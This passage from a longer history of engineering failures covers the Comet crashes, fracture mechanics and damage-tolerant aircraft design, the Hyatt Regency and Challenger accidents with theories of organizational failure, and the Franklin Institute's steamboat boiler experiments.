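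Dally (2002), in *George R. Irwin*, traces Irwin's first interest in brittle fracture to thick armour plate rather than the ships. The plate cracked when the Navy test-fired at it, although small Charpy samples of the same steel had seemed ductile. Irwin took over the laboratory's brittle fracture project in July 1946. It had been running for about five years by then, according to the University of Illinois' *George Rankin Irwin*, so it began before the winter in which the welded ships started to break.

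Shipbuilders did not need the new theory either. Cotterell, who worked in fracture mechanics for decades, concedes that brittle fracture in ships was largely a metallurgical problem and that metallurgists solved it with steels that stay ductile at lower temperatures. Until the 1960s most researchers on ship steel tried to find transition temperatures. Fracture mechanics developed faster in America, where engineers were using high-strength steel for rocket motor cases. A small crack could burst such a case, and the yielded zone was small enough for $K$ to apply. Engineers also applied the theory in the 1950s to steam-turbine rotors that had burst, and later to the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

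The ships still had a large influence on fracture theory. Cotterell calls the fractures of large welded structures, including ships, "a major spur" to it from 1940 onwards. Earlier failures did not have that effect. A steel water tower on Long Island failed by brittle fracture in 1898, and a welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium failed just before the war, but the Allies knew little about the Belgian failures. For the ships, investigators could collect plates from dozens of hulls, and they had records of the temperature and starting point of many fractures.

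The fractures also brought lasting funding. The Ship Structure Committee, whose members included the Navy and the Coast Guard, has sponsored research on fracture since 1946. Its early projects included tests of wide plates at the University of Illinois, where a machine with a capacity of 3,000,000 pounds broke steel up to six feet across. Tests on that scale helped show that a large plate can snap at a stress that a small sample of the same steel survives. According to AFGROW's *Background of Stress Intensity Factors*, the Navy was interested in Irwin's method because it wanted to understand the fractures in Liberty ship plate. The fractures therefore probably helped Irwin find support for work he had other reasons to begin.

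## The Comet crashes and the move to damage-tolerant aircraft

After a series of accidents, starting with two crashes of the de Havilland Comet in 1954, aircraft engineers needed to know how long a crack takes to grow from one length to another. Neither a stress-life curve nor Irwin's stress intensity gives that time.

The British-designed Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater pressure difference. According to the official inquiry report, the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual. Each flight stretched the cabin and let it relax once, which made one load cycle.

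### Two crashes in three months

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, near the island of Elba, a radio message from its crew broke off mid-sentence. All 35 people on board died. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and a committee considered flutter, engine fire, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings. It thought fire was the most likely cause. The designers did not suspect fatigue in the cabin, because a test section had survived 18,000 loadings. After many modifications, flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April G-ALYY, which had also just left Rome, broke up near Naples at about the same height, killing 21. The government then grounded all Comets.

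On 18 April, Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. A cabin filled with compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. Water hardly compresses, so it releases little energy in a burst. The engineers put another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both with water. For each simulated flight, they pumped more water into the cabin while flexing the wings to imitate gusts. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After about 1,830 more cycles in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch window. De Havilland had expected it to last 10,000 cycles.

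The test showed that fatigue was possible, but G-ALYP had made only 1,290 pressurized flights and G-ALYY only 900. Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the board that certified British aircraft, doubted that two cabins would both fail so early if the average life was about 3,000 flights. Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, was not surprised, because the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine at high stresses. The lives of the tested cabin and the two that crashed differed by a factor of little more than three.

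The wreckage provided stronger evidence. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with television cameras, and salvagers eventually raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft's structure. Scratches and paint marks showed that pieces of the cabin had struck the wing while the wing was still whole, so the cabin had burst first. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for the aerials of a direction finder. The first fracture had run through the corners of these windows, and experts found signs of fatigue at one corner, at the edge of a bolt hole. Salvagers recovered very little of G-ALYY, so the explanation for its loss rests mainly on its similarity to the other crash.

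### The legend of the square windows

Neither of the failures that investigators traced began at a passenger window, although popular accounts blame the crashes on square ones. G-ALYP's failure started at an aerial window in the roof, and G-ALYU's at an escape hatch. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, points out that nobody found where G-ALYY's began. The passenger windows were rectangular, about 42 by 36 centimetres, with corners rounded to a radius of 7.6 centimetres.

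The legend has some basis, since the inquiry blamed high stress around the corners of "windows and other cut-outs", and de Havilland's own test section eventually failed at a window corner. The company had calculated a stress of 193 newtons per square millimetre near the corners, less than half the strength of the alloy. After the tank test, Farnborough's engineers estimated 296 at the edge. The two figures are compatible because de Havilland's was an average over five centimetres or more, and stress drops quickly away from a hole.

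Rounder windows would have lowered the stress but not removed the bolt holes. The hole in G-ALYP was countersunk, or widened at the surface so the bolt head would lie flush. According to *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), this left a knife-edge of metal around the hole, where a crack could easily start.

### Why the maker's tests misled

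British rules required De Havilland to test the Comet's cabin at one and a third times its working pressure, but the company tested it at twice its working pressure. The company and the certifying board both believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in normal use. When regulators began to propose fatigue tests for cabins, De Havilland took the front section from the pressure tests and loaded it thousands more times.

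The earlier overload had probably made that section more durable than the aircraft in service. Suppose the stress at a corner is 300 newtons per square millimetre at working pressure and the metal yields at 350.

1. At twice the working pressure, the stress would reach 600 if the metal stayed elastic. Instead the metal at the corner stretches permanently and carries only about 350.
2. When the pressure drops, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched spot. The stress there falls by 600, from a tension of 350 to a compression of 250.
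3. On the next normal flight the stress rises by 300, to a tension of only 50.

The stress range is still 300, but the corner is now in compression for most of each cycle, which tends to hold a crack shut. Without the overload, the stress at the same corner would go from zero to a tension of 300 on every flight.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he had known about this effect but thought 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. The inquiry accepted this as reasonable at the time. It considered the overload at least a partial explanation, and noted that a stiff bulkhead near the test section's windows might also have changed the stresses. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* quotes a 1956 British rule that required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

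The investigators could explain the crashes with existing fatigue theory. They mainly learned how to test a cabin, and how misleading a test could be even when it seemed sound.

### Sixteen cracks in G-ALYR

The wreckage of G-ALYP showed where a crack had started, but nobody had watched it grow. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes tests on G-ALYR, one of several Comet fuselages that researchers later obtained for experiments. The researchers varied only the pressure, watched the cracks through an inverted periscope, and tried to repair each one before it burst the cabin. The first crack appeared after 5,248 cycles. By the end, cracks had formed at sixteen corners of windows and escape hatches, and the researchers had followed nine of the cracks throughout their growth.

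Every crack started at a countersunk rivet hole, although the general stress there was only about half that at the edge of the opening. The rivets held reinforcement meant to strengthen the corners. Most cracks became critical at about 16 centimetres, but one burst the cabin at 7 centimetres. None appeared at the roof aerial windows, where G-ALYP had failed, which suggests that the location of one failure is a poor guide to where the next will occur.

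By the time a crack was long enough to see, at about 6 millimetres, roughly 90 per cent of its life had gone. The researchers had removed the paint and knew where to look, so airline inspectors might well have found it even later. Cracks had also grown two to six times as fast in G-ALYU, where the test included wing loads. A test with pressure alone therefore overestimated the life.

### Safe-life, fail-safe and damage-tolerant design

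The Comet was a safe-life design. After the crashes, airliner manufacturers began to adopt fail-safe design. Damage tolerance came later and drew on both approaches.

| Method | Assumption | How engineers keep the aircraft safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-life | A new structure has no significant cracks | They retire it after a fixed number of flights, well below its life in tests |
| Fail-safe | Any one part may break | They provide other parts that can carry the load until somebody finds the break |
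| Damage-tolerant | Cracks may be present from the first day | They calculate how fast cracks grow and inspect before any becomes dangerous |

A safe life has to allow for the large variation between individual aircraft. To allow for this, the US Air Force later divided the life measured in a test by four. Under that rule, the Comet's tank test would have given a safe life of 765 flights, which would have retired both aircraft before they crashed but would have been far too short to be economic. De Havilland's misleading test would have given about 4,500 flights, so neither aircraft would have been retired before it crashed.

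A fail-safe cabin may have straps around it to stop a running crack. Later calculations cited by Wanhill and colleagues showed that without such straps, the Comet's shell could survive a long crack along some lines but not others. In the 1950s engineers had to demonstrate this protection by experiment because fracture mechanics was not yet advanced enough. In the US Air Force report *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010) consider fail-safe design the greatest improvement in the structural safety of airliners and count about 40 cases in which it prevented a catastrophe.

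### The F-111 and flaws from the factory

After wings broke on several B-47 bombers in 1958, the US Air Force instead required full-scale fatigue tests and safe-life calculations based on Miner's rule. On 22 December 1969, a nearly new F-111 fighter-bomber lost its left wing on a training flight. The aircraft had flown for only about 105 hours, and the load was less than half of what the designers had allowed for.

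The wing pivoted on a fitting of very strong steel, which had left the factory with a flaw 23 millimetres long and 6 deep that inspectors had missed. Fatigue enlarged the flaw slightly, and then the steel snapped. Engineers eventually put the F-111 through 40,000 simulated hours in a full-scale test, ten times its intended life. But the result did not apply to aircraft with flaws that the test specimen lacked, and the safe-life method did not account for cracks present from the start.

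For the existing F-111s, engineers put the whole aircraft under load at −40°C. Cold makes steel less tough, so a dangerous crack should break the part on the ground. By Irwin's formula, if the cold lowers the toughness by a quarter, the critical crack length under the same stress falls to 56 per cent of its value in warm air. Any crack in an aircraft that passes must be shorter than that, so engineers can calculate how long it can fly before the next test.

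In 1974 the Air Force began to require designers to assume that new structures contained flaws. For structures that relied on slow crack growth, they had to assume a 1.27-millimetre flaw at the corner of a fastener hole. Tiffany and colleagues write that the F-111 accident "accelerated" this change, and that losses from structural failure then fell greatly. Early cracks in the wings of the C-5A, a large transport aircraft, had also contributed to the change.

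### Paris's law and the time between inspections

To use an assumed flaw, an engineer has to calculate how fast it will grow. The American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues had proposed a way to do this in the early 1960s, before the F-111 crashed. They related the growth of a crack in each cycle to the range of the stress intensity, $\Delta K$:

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C(\Delta K)^m, \qquad \Delta K = \Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}.$$

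Here $a$ is the half-length of a crack in a wide plate, $N$ is the number of cycles and $\Delta\sigma$ is the stress range. $C$ and $m$ come from tests on the material. For $m = 3$, adding up the growth from $a_0$ to $a_f$ gives

$$N = \frac{2}{C\,\Delta\sigma^3\pi^{3/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_0}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_f}}\right).$$

If $C = 10^{-11}$, with lengths in metres and stresses in megapascals, and the stress range is 100 megapascals, a crack takes about 910,000 cycles to grow from a half-length of 1 millimetre to 25 millimetres. A crack that starts at 4 millimetres takes about 340,000. The first 3 millimetres of growth therefore take up more than 60 per cent of the cycles. These are round values for illustration, and the window cracks in G-ALYR grew far faster.

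The Air Force required that damage in an inspectable structure not become critical within two inspection periods, so that inspectors who missed a crack once would have another chance to find it. The time between inspections can therefore be at most half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can reliably find to the critical size.

| Smallest crack inspectors can find (half-length) | Cycles until 25 mm | Longest time between inspections, in cycles |
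|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 910,000 | 455,000 |
| 4 mm | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| 10 mm | 130,000 | 65,000 |

A better inspection method helps more here than a tougher metal. If the part could survive a crack of 50 millimetres instead of 25, a 1-millimetre crack would take only 7 per cent longer to become critical. Stress matters most, because doubling the stress range makes a crack grow eight times as fast.

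The law has limits that matter in aircraft. It does not reliably describe very short cracks, whose growth depends on details of the hole and the metal's grain. In some riveted cabin joints, three-quarters of the joint's life passed before steady crack growth began, while in some high-performance aircraft it began almost at once. This simple form of the law also uses only the stress range, so it would predict the same crack growth in de Havilland's overloaded test section as in an ordinary Comet.

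### Lusaka and the rule of 1978

The Boeing 707 was a fail-safe design. On 14 May 1977 a 707 freighter was about to land at Lusaka in Zambia when its right horizontal stabilizer, one of the two small wings at the tail, broke off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people on board.

A fatigue crack had grown from a fastener hole in the upper part of the stabilizer's rear spar. The designers had built the spar from several members so that the others could carry the load if one broke. According to the official findings, reproduced in the Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* (2022), the prescribed inspections could not detect a partial crack in the upper member, though they would probably have revealed a complete break. But once that member broke completely, the rest of the spar failed before anyone could find the damage.

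Boeing had also stiffened the stabilizer for this heavier version of the 707 by replacing much of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. FAA's *Boeing 707-300* explains that the stronger structure brought higher fatigue loads than the designers expected. Nobody had fatigue-tested the redesigned stabilizer before certification, and a full-scale test after the accident reproduced the failure. Existing theory was enough to analyse the break. Howard (1986), in *Fracture of an Aircraft Horizontal Stabilizer*, used fracture mechanics and the data in the accident report to estimate the metal's toughness and how much load had shifted within the stabilizer when the crack stopped.

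The need for inspection was also already known. According to Lincoln, a US Air Force engineer, the loss of an F-4 fighter in January 1973 had shown that a structure is fail-safe only if inspectors can find the broken part before the next one gives way. The FAA, the American regulator, added damage tolerance to its rule for airliners in 1978, after the Lusaka crash and the 1976 loss of an Avro 748 airliner in Argentina.

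The new rule mistakenly left out the explicit requirement for fail-safe design, which the committee behind the rule had intended to keep. In 2010, Tiffany and colleagues were still asking for it to be restored. They also warned that inspectors may grow complacent after searching many times for rare flaws and finding none, which would seriously weaken a system that depends on inspection.

### Aloha Airlines and cracks that join

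On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof over Hawaii. One flight attendant was swept out, but the pilots landed safely. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, mostly after short flights in warm, damp sea air. Downer uses this accident as his example of an epistemic accident.

Adhesive and rivets held the skin panels together where they overlapped. The adhesive was supposed to spread the load along the whole joint, but it had bonded poorly, moisture got in, and the joint came unstuck, leaving the rivets to carry the load. Their countersunk holes left knife-edges in the thin skin, much as the bolt hole in G-ALYP had 34 years earlier. Small cracks grew from many holes in the same row and suddenly joined. Straps that should have stopped the tear had also come unstuck.

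A calculation for a single crack makes such a joint look safer than it is. If the rivet holes are 4 millimetres across and their centres are 25 millimetres apart, cracks growing towards each other from neighbouring holes would meet when each is about 10 millimetres long. They will probably join sooner, because the strip of metal between them gives way. Small cracks can also weaken the metal enough for a long crack to run past a strap that would normally stop it.

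The engineer Thomas Swift had discussed the danger of many simultaneous cracks less than a year earlier. Boeing had been issuing instructions since 1972 to inspect the joints, which the airline had not maintained properly. TU Delft's teaching text *Safety Philosophies* (2018) uses the case to show that damage tolerance does not guarantee safety by itself. The aircraft predated the 1978 rule, so the case is a poor test of the rule as a design standard, but it shows the danger of depending on inspections that an airline fails to carry out.

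After the accident, manufacturers and regulators set up programmes to control corrosion and find such widespread cracking in old aircraft. They also became less willing to rely on repeated inspections and repairs. In 2011 the FAA introduced a "limit of validity" for large airliners, based on full-scale fatigue tests that show when widespread cracking begins. Wanhill and colleagues note that this in effect gives each type a safe life again, alongside the inspections.

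## Hyatt Regency and Challenger: accidents that taught organizational lessons

The Aloha accident involved poor maintenance and a gap in the usual crack calculations. Existing physics explained two other American accidents of the 1980s. In Kansas City in 1981, two hotel walkways fell because a connection was too weak for its load. In 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up because cold rubber seals leaked.

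### One rod or two

On the evening of 17 July 1981, a crowd had gathered for a dance in the lobby of the year-old Hyatt Regency hotel. Two walkways hung across the lobby, the fourth-floor one directly above the second-floor one. The upper walkway gave way and both fell, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200 (Hoke, 2011).

The city's mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) traced the collapse to the points where steel rods held up the beams under the upper walkway. Each beam was a hollow box made of two steel channels welded together along their edges. At each of these points, a rod passed through holes in the box, and a nut and washer underneath supported the beam.

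Suppose each walkway puts a load $P$ on each of its rods. In the original design, one long rod ran from the ceiling through the upper beam and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam. Each nut held up one walkway and bore a load of $P$. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced the long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the ceiling to the upper beam, and the other ran from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The lower walkway now hung from the upper beam, so the nut under that beam had to bear

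$$P + P = 2P.$$

The same thing happens when two people hang from a rope and the lower one lets go to hold the other's ankles. The rope carries the same load, but the upper person's grip now has to support both of them.

The building code called for a factor of safety of at least 1.67. Marshall and colleagues built copies of the connection and loaded them until they failed, which gave these figures for the upper beam:

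| Upper connection | One rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load, pounds | 20,300 | 40,700 |
| Strength expected under the code, pounds | 33,900 | 68,000 |
| Strength estimated from tests, pounds | 20,500 | 18,600 |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The original connection was too weak, since it could barely bear its design load. It would still have held that evening, because the walkways carried at most about 63 people, far fewer than the code allowed for. With two rods, the most heavily loaded connection had to bear about 21,400 pounds, only 2,500 of which came from the people. The weight of the walkways alone slightly exceeded that connection's estimated strength. Once any connection failed, the neighbouring connections could not bear the extra load.

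The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed. But STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* reports that neither of the two responsible engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, reviewed the drawings that showed the change. A technician checked sizes and materials, although the firm's policy required more than that for a connection with no backup. His check did not trace the load from one part to the next, so it could not reveal that the load had doubled. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2007), the engineer in charge blamed a breakdown in communication with the associate he had assigned the project to.

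The engineers had another chance to find the mistake. After a collapse in the lobby during construction in October 1979, Gillum promised the owner a thorough design check of the roof, according to the chronology in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. Over the following weeks the engineers assured the owner that the whole lobby was safe. A Missouri tribunal later found the two engineers and their firm grossly negligent, and they lost their licences. Texas A&M University (2017) dates the decision to 14 November 1985.

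### What engineers knew about cold O-rings

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster rocket.

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second in case the first leaked. At ignition, the pressure opened each joint slightly within a fraction of a second. The rings had to spring outwards as fast as the gap widened, but cold rubber springs back slowly.

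Engineers had doubted the joint for years. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close under pressure, but a test in 1977 showed that it opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. In 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup but continued to fly the shuttles.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and hot gas left black soot behind the first ring in two of these joints. Thiokol then squeezed a ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

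### The night before the launch

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah discussed it by telephone with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the new data did not change the reasons for accepting the joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, could not quantify the danger when asked.

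Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw they were getting nowhere. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the motor would fail, whereas NASA normally expected them to prove it would work. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the objections. The Commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer.

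The engineers' case suffered from the way the participants compared the data. Seven earlier flights had shown heat damage in joints of this type, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. Those seven alone show no clear pattern, and according to the Commission they were the only flights the managers compared by temperature. Adding the undamaged flights gives a different result:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
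|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the warm flights lost its boosters at sea, which leaves 23 that engineers could inspect. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is

$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4} = \frac{35}{8855},$$

or about 1 in 250.

That comparison leaves out another cause of damage. In early 1984 Thiokol raised the air pressure it used to check these joints for leaks, and the extra pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. All four cold flights came after the change. Six of the fifteen flights at the higher pressure had damage, and if temperature had no effect, the chance that those six would include the four coldest is about 1 in 90. Counting only these flights makes the link with cold weaker, but it is still hard to dismiss. No flight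 record could show what would happen at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature the Commission lists for *Challenger*'s joints.

### A flawed decision or a normal one

The Rogers Commission blamed the decision to launch Challenger largely on poor communication and pressure. It thought top officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

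The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argued that each time a damaged ring came back, engineers and managers analysed it, found a reason to accept it, and used it as the standard for judging the next one. She called this process the "normalization of deviance". In her view, the managers had not knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. Because every step followed official procedure, they and the engineers did not see that they were accepting more and more danger.

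Much of the Commission's own evidence fits this. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. By 1984 NASA was accepting damage to them because the calculated maximum loss was 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory. In April 1985 a ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy responded by formally restricting launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this way of deciding to Russian roulette.

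The two accounts differ on whether better communication would have prevented the accident. NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the damage in August 1985. The Commission considered the briefing sufficient reason to fix the joint before the next flight, yet the flights continued, which supports Vaughan. But not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 of a catastrophe with "loss of human life", and Thiokol's engineers at first persuaded their management to recommend a delay. Vaughan answers that the engineers lost the argument because NASA's engineering culture required figures, and they had few. Her theory explains the years of accepted damage well, but the Commission's emphasis on customer pressure seems to explain Thiokol's reversal that night better.

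In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after a piece of foam insulation damaged its wing. NASA had grown used to foam striking its shuttles, much as it had to damaged O-rings. Vaughan's theory would lead us to expect this if NASA had not changed enough. But normalization is much easier to recognize after an accident, because organizations accept small departures from their plans all the time, and most of these do no harm.

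### Theories of organizational failure

Some of the main theories in this field are older than either accident. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official accident reports and concluded that a disaster usually follows an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which people miss warning signs or explain them away because the signs conflict with what everyone believes. The O-ring record fits this closely. Disasters without such signs would count against the theory. Its main weakness is hindsight. Any large organization has unexplained oddities on file, and a researcher who reads only about disasters cannot tell which ones are dangerous.

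Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which grew out of Three Mile Island, classifies systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and in a tightly coupled one, a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow predicted that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Evidence that good management prevents nearly all such accidents would count against the theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the two properties are too vaguely defined to measure, and that Three Mile Island itself is a poor example of a normal accident because a similar valve failure at another plant had given warning eighteen months earlier. The Hyatt and *Challenger* accidents are not good examples either, since each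 can be traced to one weak part.

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these organizations reported their own mistakes, checked one another's work, and in an emergency deferred to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. Their theory of high-reliability organizations predicts that these habits keep accidents rare even in the systems Perrow considered most dangerous. The prediction would be wrong if organizations with these habits had as many accidents as similar ones without them, but the early studies could not test this because they included only organizations chosen for their good records. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He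 found a surprising number of close calls, though none had led to nuclear war, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

All three theories apply beyond the organizations that failed, so they are more than lessons from single cases. But nobody can use them to calculate when an accident will happen, the way an engineer can calculate the load at which a column will buckle.

### Could a specialist have predicted the failure?

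One test of whether an accident was organizational or exposed missing science is whether a competent specialist could have predicted the failure from published knowledge. If so, the organization failed to use that knowledge.

Existing engineering knowledge was nearly enough to predict the failure of the Hyatt walkways. Anyone who worked out the forces on the upper beam would have seen the load double. The standard formula allowed 21,300 pounds on each upper rod, about half of what the code's loads required, so a specialist could have rejected the design for that reason alone. The rods did not break, though, and the strength of the connection that failed was harder to predict. The usual design manual did not include this type of connection, and Marshall and colleagues concluded that nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength without tests or a proven method of calculation. But the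 published rules called for reinforcement where a concentrated load might overstress a thin beam, and these beams had none.

The *Challenger* case is less clear. The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link between cold and damage, but an outside specialist would have needed access to the flight records, which Thiokol and NASA held. The Commission also found that neither organization fully understood how the joint sealed. The laboratory evidence was mixed. In Thiokol's test at 50°F, the cold ring failed to follow the metal, but the test left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into the gap. Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring under pressure appeared to seal in time, though not in a real joint. A specialist with all this evidence could have predicted a higher risk of a leak, but probably not that this particular flight would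 fail. The answer is similarly divided for the Quebec Bridge, where management faults combined with a real lack of knowledge about large columns.

A less demanding criterion is whether a specialist could have seen that nobody had shown the design to be safe. In both accidents, a specialist could easily have seen this. Nobody had tested the Hyatt connection, and the coldest full-scale booster test that Mulloy knew of was at 40°F (4°C). But many successful designs would also meet this criterion, including the Forth Bridge, which was larger than anything its engineers could test.

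## Boiler explosions and the bodies that investigate accidents

In the 1820s, no specialist could explain why American steamboat boilers burst. The first deadly explosion was on the *Washington*, near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, another 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers and 45 elsewhere in the country over the next three decades. On 24 February 1830, a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives then asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents.

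Ingham sent two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help, saying the matter was none of the government's business. That August he read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts, had begun its own inquiry. The Institute could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay. This was the first time the US government had funded private research.

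### Testing the rival explanations

People who worked with steam had many theories about the explosions. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) lists the popular ones, including lightning, poor iron, and hydrogen collecting in the boiler. Some witnesses had reported a blue flame just before the blast. Other people blamed low water, which exposed the flues (the pipes that carry hot gas through the boiler) and let them overheat. The committee wanted to establish "what are certainly not causes" as well as what the causes were.

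Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, so they could watch the water, and a three-foot iron one inside a brick furnace. They also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia. Their experiments refuted three common beliefs.

| Belief | Result |
|---|---|
| Water in a hot boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen explodes | The water did not split |
| Water injected into very hot steam flashes into more steam and bursts the boiler | The pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water |
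| Only a sudden rise in pressure causes an explosion | A slow rise burst a boiler just as violently |

The committee also studied safety devices. A safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high, but it can stick, and some crews held it shut to go faster. French law therefore also required boilers to have a plate of soft alloy that would melt and let out the steam if the boiler overheated. The Institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plate less reliable. To prevent this, Bache put the alloy inside a metal tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

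### Hoop stress and red-hot iron

Walter Johnson, who led the tests on boiler metals, also explained how to calculate the stress in a boiler's shell. Imagine a cylinder of diameter $D$ and wall thickness $t$, cut in half lengthwise. For each inch of length, steam at pressure $p$ pushes the halves apart with a force $pD$. The metal on the two sides has an area of $2t$, so it has to bear a stress of

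$$\sigma = \frac{pD}{2t}.$$

Engineers call this the hoop stress because it acts around the cylinder like the tension in a barrel hoop. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe the typical boiler on western rivers as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the hoop stress is

$$\frac{100 \times 42}{2 \times 0.25} = 8{,}400\ \text{psi}.$$

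The stress along the length of the boiler is half the stress around its circumference, so a uniform cylinder splits along its side before its ends blow off.

Johnson measured the strength of iron boiler plate at different temperatures. The last column of the table shows the pressure, calculated with the hoop stress formula, at which the 42-inch boiler would burst if all its metal were at that temperature.

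| Temperature of the iron | Strength, psi | Bursting pressure, psi |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 56,000 | 667 |
| 570°F (299°C) | 66,500 | 792 |
| 1,050°F (566°C) | 32,000 | 381 |
| 1,240°F (671°C) | 22,000 | 262 |
| 1,317°F (714°C) | 9,000 | 107 |

Moderate heat made the iron stronger, but red heat took away most of its strength. A red-hot boiler could therefore burst at close to its ordinary working pressure, without any exploding gas or surge of steam. Real boilers were weaker than the table suggests, because a seam with a single row of rivets has little more than half the strength of the plate.

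Red-hot metal could also raise the pressure. Johnson dropped heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of iron produced about one pound of steam. This is plausible, because nine pounds of iron cooling from a dull red heat to 100°C gives off roughly enough heat to boil away a pound of water already at boiling point. Bernhardt reports that, at this rate, water suddenly covering the bare flues of a typical boiler would produce a pressure of 906 psi, enough to burst it even if its shell were cold. The real rise was probably smaller, since the heat would take time to pass into the water and some steam would escape.

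The Institute produced refutations and new measurements rather than a new law. But it could not have got either from a single wrecked boiler, because the explosion destroyed most of the evidence of how hot the metal had been.

### Why explosions went on

The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Congress did nothing until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, but *Invention & Technology* reports 117 survivors among more than 300 passengers, which suggests a higher toll.

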